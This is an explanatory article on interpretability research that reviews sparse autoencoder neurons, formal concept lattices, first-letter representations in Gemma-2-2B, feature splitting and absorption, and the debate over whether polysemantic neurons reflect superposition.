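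Searching through thousands of neurons also makes lucky matches more likely. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) corrected for this in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The study compared the model's 2,304 neurons with the diagnoses of emergency patients and took the most striking neuron-diagnosis pair for each of four prediction tasks. In one task, the neuron had the strongest association with its diagnosis of all 2,304, but the corrected p-value was 1.00, because some neuron would rank first even by chance. Two of the four pairs remained statistically significant. The best had a selectivity of 0.73, where 1 means that the neuron stands out for one diagnosis and no other.

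On artificial data, Zhang and colleagues compared ranking neurons individually with an exhaustive search of small autoencoders. The two methods reached nearly the same best F1, but ranking used more neurons. The N with the best score is therefore more of an upper estimate of how many neurons are needed to represent a concept.

A bigger loss occurs between the image model and the autoencoder. A linear classifier trained on the image model's activations reached an F1 of about 0.998, compared with 0.897 for Top-K units and 0.752 for ReLU units. These are presumably averages over the classes, because the tench class scored higher than that with both types of unit. The comparison favours the classifier, which learned from the labels and was scored on its own training data. Still, an autoencoder's failure to isolate a class is poor evidence that the original model doesn't represent it.

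### A class left out of training

Zhang and colleagues tested whether units can detect a concept that is new to the autoencoder. They trained autoencoders without any pictures of tench, then used labeled pictures of tench only to choose the units.

| Autoencoder | F1 for tench, trained with it | F1 for tench, trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| ReLU | 0.87 | 0.74 |

The Top-K score of 0.98 came from a single neuron, while the score of 0.80 required a combination of neurons. Without tench in the training data, the ReLU unit had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.61, so nearly everything it picked out was tench, but it missed 39 percent of the tench data. Errors for the other nine classes changed by at most 0.012.

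Finding a unit that detects a concept therefore does not prove that the autoencoder was trained on examples of that concept. Tench is a favourable case because it is the easiest of the ten classes to separate in the image model's activations. Only the autoencoder's training excluded fish, so the image model itself may also have learned about them.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a low F1 score for one concept, with the scores for others unaffected, could be a sign that the concept is new. But calculating F1 requires labels, so someone must already have the concept in mind.

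### Formal concept analysis

The F1 search finds a good unit, but it doesn't show whether a better one exists. Formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that organizes objects by the attributes they share, can settle this for exact matches. Zhang and colleagues treat inputs as the objects and neurons as the attributes. Suppose an autoencoder has four neurons and the data are five pictures, with a dot for each active neuron:

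| Picture | N₁ | N₂ | N₃ | N₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | • | • | • | |
| Poodle | • | • | • | |
| Wolf | • | • | | |
| Cat | • | | | • |
| Car | | | • | • |

For a concept C, let f(C) be the set of neurons active on every example of C. For a set of neurons M, let g(M) be the set of inputs that activate all of them. Applying f and then g gives the region that the concept's neurons share:

| Concept C | f(C) | g(f(C)) | Exact match? |
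|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (beagle, poodle) | N₁, N₂, N₃ | Beagle, poodle | Yes |
| Cat | N₁, N₄ | Cat | Yes |
| Wolf | N₁, N₂ | Beagle, poodle, wolf | No |
| Pet (beagle, poodle, cat) | N₁ | Beagle, poodle, wolf, cat | No |

A concept C has an exact unit in this autoencoder if and only if f(C) contains at least one neuron and g(f(C)) equals C. A unit that covers C can use only neurons from f(C), and leaving some out can only enlarge the region. So if g(f(C)) contains a picture outside C, every unit that covers C contains that picture too. No unit in this autoencoder can separate the wolf from the dogs, even if suitable half-spaces exist, because none of the four neurons has a boundary in the right place.

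A region is closed if g(f(·)) leaves it unchanged. The 16 possible groups of neurons in the example, counting the empty group, have only nine different regions, and these are the closed ones. Mathematicians call a closed region, paired with all the neurons active throughout it, a formal concept, which need not match any human concept.

The formal concepts, ordered by inclusion, form a lattice. Any two have a meet, the largest concept contained in both, and a join, the smallest concept containing both. The meet is the overlap of the two regions. We find the join by keeping only the neurons that the two descriptions share. Dog and cat share only N₁, so their join also contains the wolf.

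The lattice also helps predict labeling mistakes. The region for "wolf" contains the wolf and both dogs, so its F1 is 0.5 for "wolf" but 0.8 for "dog". Anyone who labels this unit with the best-matching concept will call it a dog detector. Zhang and colleagues predict the confusion by finding which other concept has the largest share of its examples inside the region. Here that concept is "dog", with 100 percent.

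They tested this on 12 partly overlapping clusters in the plane, using the units from the F1 search. If a concept's region contained another whole concept, the best label for its unit was wrong in 83 percent of cases for ReLU and 80 percent for Top-K. If the region contained no other whole concept but lay below another concept in the hierarchy, the label was wrong in less than 5 percent of cases. When a label was wrong, it matched the predicted concept 70 to 74 percent of the time, while a random guess among the other 11 would match 9 percent of the time.

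The clusters had no built-in hierarchy, but the neurons' regions appeared to form one. The regions for inner clusters covered 92 to 95 percent of their outer neighbours, while those for outer clusters covered 70 to 73 percent of their inner neighbours. Half-spaces extend outward without limit, which may explain part of this difference. One neuron's region may therefore contain another's because of where the clusters lie rather than what they mean.

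### First letters in Gemma-2-2B

Zhang and colleagues then applied the analysis to 36 sparse autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B. The inputs were 168,964 tokens made of English letters, and the main concepts were the tokens' first letters. This task has exact labels and a known hierarchy, in which every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s".

The classical definition of f works badly here because few neurons are active on every token with a given letter. Zhang and colleagues therefore accepted neurons that are active on at least 70 percent of a letter's tokens. But each neuron misses different tokens, so intersecting them all can exclude most of the letter's tokens. If ten neurons were each active on a random 80 percent, all ten would be active on only 11 percent. Zhang and colleagues instead represented each letter by the most specific accepted neuron, meaning the one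 active on the fewest tokens.

This neuron closely matched its letter in only 5 percent of the 936 combinations of autoencoder and letter. A match counts as close if at least 70 percent of the tokens that activate the neuron start with the letter. In 55 percent of combinations, the neuron did not cover all the tokens of any other letter, but it was much too broad, typically active on 2.7 times as many tokens as start with its letter. For the letter b, the extra tokens included "getBean" and "listBox". Most of these neurons seem to represent something like "this letter near the start". Choosing the neuron with the best F1 instead also gave close matches in 5 percent of combinations. A linear probe on the language model's own activations identified the first letter with 95.8 percent accuracy, so those activations do contain the information.

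The human hierarchy mostly disappeared too. Zhang and colleagues checked 1,614 nested pairs of concepts, such as "st" and "s", in all 36 autoencoders:

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Smaller concept's neuron inside the larger one's | 0.8% |
| Same neuron for both concepts | 39.4% |
| Neither neuron inside the other | 29.3% |
| No suitable neuron for the larger concept | 30.1% |
| Larger concept's neuron inside the smaller one's | 0.4% |

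The 0.8 percent figure overstates the mismatch. In the second row, the smaller concept has no neuron of its own but still lies inside the larger one's region. In the third row, concepts are really reorganized. For example, "tw" can end up under "w" instead of "t", because the neuron for "w" is also active on tokens with "w" in second place and is the more specific of the two. About 27 percent of two-letter prefixes ended up outside their first letter's neuron in this way, compared with 1.4 percent for random subsets of the same size. Weekdays had their own neurons, but these usually lay outside the neuron for "time".

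Starting from the neurons gave more meaningful hierarchies. When a neuron lay inside another that was active on less than 1 percent of tokens, it was a special case of the outer neuron in 70 percent of pairs, as with neurons for Reuters and CNN inside one for news media. This fell to 3 percent when the outer neuron was active on more than 10 percent of tokens. Since 87 percent of the inner neurons lay inside one of these broad neurons, most of the inclusions had no clear meaning.

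Zhang and colleagues found that tokens that activated both neurons in a pair were easier to describe than tokens that activated only one. They took 120 pairs of neurons that were active together much more often than chance, and had a language model write rules for each set of tokens. The rules had an F1 above 0.7 for 31 percent of the sets that activated both neurons, but for only 1 to 4 percent of the sets that activated one. In one pair, one neuron responded to forms of "add" and the other to verbs of sorting and arranging. The tokens that activated both were verbs such as "add", "insert" and "delete", and the rule for them had an F1 of 0.94.

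Geometry doesn't explain this contrast, because for two ReLU neurons, the region where only the first is active and the region where both are active are both convex. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the overlap usually contains the most typical examples of both neurons, while the regions where only one is active contain less typical ones. But even a strong overlap can be meaningless. Some pairs were active together 18 times as often as expected by chance, yet the language model found no pattern in the tokens that activated both.

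The measure affects how convincing such rules look. In a separate test of randomly chosen neurons, the language model found a rule for 79 percent, but only 26 percent passed on new tokens. To pass, a rule needed a balanced accuracy of at least 0.75. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of the neuron's tokens that the rule accepts and the share of other tokens that it rejects.

Oikarinen and colleagues check a measure by adding false labels and seeing whether the score falls. Balanced accuracy can barely change under this check. Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 of 100,000 tokens, and a rule accepts those 1,000 and 1,000 others. Half of the tokens it accepts are wrong, but its balanced accuracy is still 0.995. F1 falls to 0.67, as it should, but it would stay high on a sample without realistic proportions of active and inactive tokens, as with the rule for the letter b.

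The Gemma study covers isolated tokens, so it can't show how the autoencoders represent concepts that depend on a sentence. Zhang and colleagues also set the thresholds by hand and added some of the checks after seeing the first results.

### Lattices from labeled attributes

A language model's activations may contain more of the human hierarchy than its autoencoders' neurons do. In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Xiong (2026) starts from human attributes such as "can fly" and "has feathers". For each attribute, Xiong uses labeled words to find the direction in activation space that best separates those with the attribute from those without it. This direction and a threshold halfway between the two groups' average positions define a half-space. A concept is the intersection of its attributes' half-spaces, like a unit whose neurons researchers have fitted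 to labels. "Eagle" lies inside "bird" because it has all the attributes of "bird" and some more.

Xiong tested three language models on animals, plants, food, events and cognition. The words and their hierarchy came from WordNet, a database that records which concepts are kinds of others, while another language model, GPT-4o, supplied the attributes. These are the ranges of F1 over all models and subjects:

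| Task | Fitted directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether a concept has an attribute | 70–83% | 45–50% |
| Predict whether one concept is a kind of another | 57–77% | 33–51% |

Xiong proves that directions with thresholds always give a lattice, but so does any table of objects and attributes, even one filled in at random. The evidence for the hypothesis is therefore the agreement with WordNet, which is well above chance but far from complete.

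These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.8 percent in Gemma. Xiong studied meanings instead of spelling, and predicted the hierarchy from a graded score based on each concept's average position, without requiring one region to contain another. Xiong also used labels to find the directions, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its neurons without labels. The two studies suggest that a model can represent a hierarchy that its autoencoder's neurons don't reproduce.

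### Feature splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when a broad neuron in a small autoencoder corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger autoencoder. Ideally, the narrower neurons would divide the broad neuron's region with little overlap. Zhang and colleagues took the region for each letter in a Top-K autoencoder with about 4,000 neurons and looked for its fragments in one with about 65,000. With 40 active neurons per token, a letter typically had 579 fragments, which covered 75 percent of the region. On average, 1.9 of them were active on each covered token, so they overlapped slightly. With 640 active neurons per token, there were 39,400 fragments and about 511 were active on each token, so they did not divide the region cleanly.

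Feature absorption is a side effect of training an autoencoder to use few neurons. Suppose the activation of every token that starts with "st" is the sum of a vector u for "starts with s" and a vector v for "starts with st". An autoencoder could reconstruct this activation with two neurons, one that outputs u and one that outputs v. If the second neuron outputs u + v instead, it can reconstruct the activation alone. The first neuron is then inactive on tokens that start with "st", which someone who labeled it "starts with s" wouldn't expect.

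David Chanin and colleagues studied this problem in *A is for Absorption*, using the first-letter task. They count a token as absorbed if a probe correctly identifies its first letter, the letter's main neurons are inactive, and another active neuron supplies a large part of the letter's direction. Using this test, Zhang and colleagues found the highest absorption rates, 22 to 32 percent, in large Top-K autoencoders with 20 to 40 active neurons. Top-K autoencoders with at least 160 active neurons had rates of 2.4 percent or less.

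Zhang and colleagues propose that absorption occurs between two concepts that overlap without either containing the other. The usual explanation is that a specific neuron, the child, absorbs part of a more general one, the parent. In one autoencoder, the neuron for s missed 682 test tokens that start with s, and one other neuron absorbed 306 of them. Only 56 percent of the tokens that activated that other neuron started with s. The rest had "st" elsewhere, as in "estanding" and "RestController". The neuron therefore seems to represent "st" anywhere in a token rather than a special case of "starts with s".

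They found 7,067 absorbing neurons in all, and none lay inside its parent's region. This is partly true by definition, because an absorbing neuron has to be active where the parent is not. About half of these neurons' tokens didn't start with the letter, which is more informative.

In Top-K autoencoders, competition explains why the parent is inactive. With 20 active neurons per token, the parent had a positive score on 85 to 96 percent of the tokens where only the child was active, but at least 20 other neurons scored higher. In the largest Top-K autoencoders, allowing more active neurons per token (L₀) made the parent active on more of the child's tokens, from 41 percent at L₀ = 40 to 91 percent at 160 and 99 percent at 640. At 640, the parent was also active on at least half the tokens for each of about nine letters, so polysemanticity had replaced absorption.

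Not every missed token is absorbed. Many neurons for b missed Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber-", but only 1 of the 84 such verbs that the probe classified correctly had been absorbed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Gemma encodes the first letter of these words only weakly.

### The dispute over polysemantic neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the early image model InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which unrelated features share a neuron. Another possibility is that the neuron detects a property common to both, such as sleekness. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an explanatory article, describes a test of this alternative. If the neuron detected sleekness, pictures designed to activate it strongly should also show other sleek things, such as snakes or ferrets. The article reports that researchers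 found only cats and cars.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata helped develop methods for studying single neurons at OpenAI and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape found in both cats and cars. Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one pattern and adds related ones.

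These explanations predict different responses to new pictures. If the neuron detects a V shape, it should respond to V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars, and respond less to cats and cars without the shape. The earlier test is evidence against the neuron detecting V shapes in general, but it covered only very strong activations, which may not be typical of the neuron's behavior.

A neuron can have two unrelated meanings without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways this can happen, including when features are perpendicular but don't line up with the neurons. Suppose a layer of two neurons stores one feature as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both, although the layer has as many neurons as features and the features don't interfere. Rotating the coordinates would give each feature its own axis.

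Cammarata attributes the tangled appearance of InceptionV1's later layers to problems in its architecture, made worse by weak tools. When researchers first studied the last layer, almost none of its neurons seemed interpretable. Cammarata reports that 99 to 100 percent of them are interpretable in a model with a better architecture but the same size and training data. If so, having too few neurons did not make polysemanticity in that layer unavoidable.

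*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons in language models as sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. The model tested for sparsity uses some of its parts for each token, and those parts contain 4,096 neurons. Keeping only the 320 strongest raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by just 2.9 percent. These neurons are gated, so the half-space tests don't apply to them directly.

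inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same increase in 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent between the smallest and largest models, while the number per token grew about twentyfold. Each neuron could be easy to describe and a prediction still be hard to follow, because it depends on so many of them. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that outsiders can't tell whether these methods work on commercial models with unpublished architectures, though at least some probably do.

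Other researchers are more doubtful. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models.

Part of the dispute is about vocabulary. In *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue that machines have some concepts that people have no words for. They propose adding new words for these concepts to a language model and training it to use them. Zhang and colleagues similarly define polysemanticity relative to a list of human concepts. A neuron active for cats and cars is polysemantic if the list contains only "cat" and "car", but not if the list also contains a concept that covers exactly the inputs that activate the neuron.

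Both accounts of the cat-and-car neuron describe the same set of pictures among those already examined, so on this view they don't conflict. But one can invent a word for any set of pictures, including a random one. The new word explains something only if people can use it to predict which new pictures will activate the neuron, and predictions based on "V shape" still differ from those based on "cat or car".
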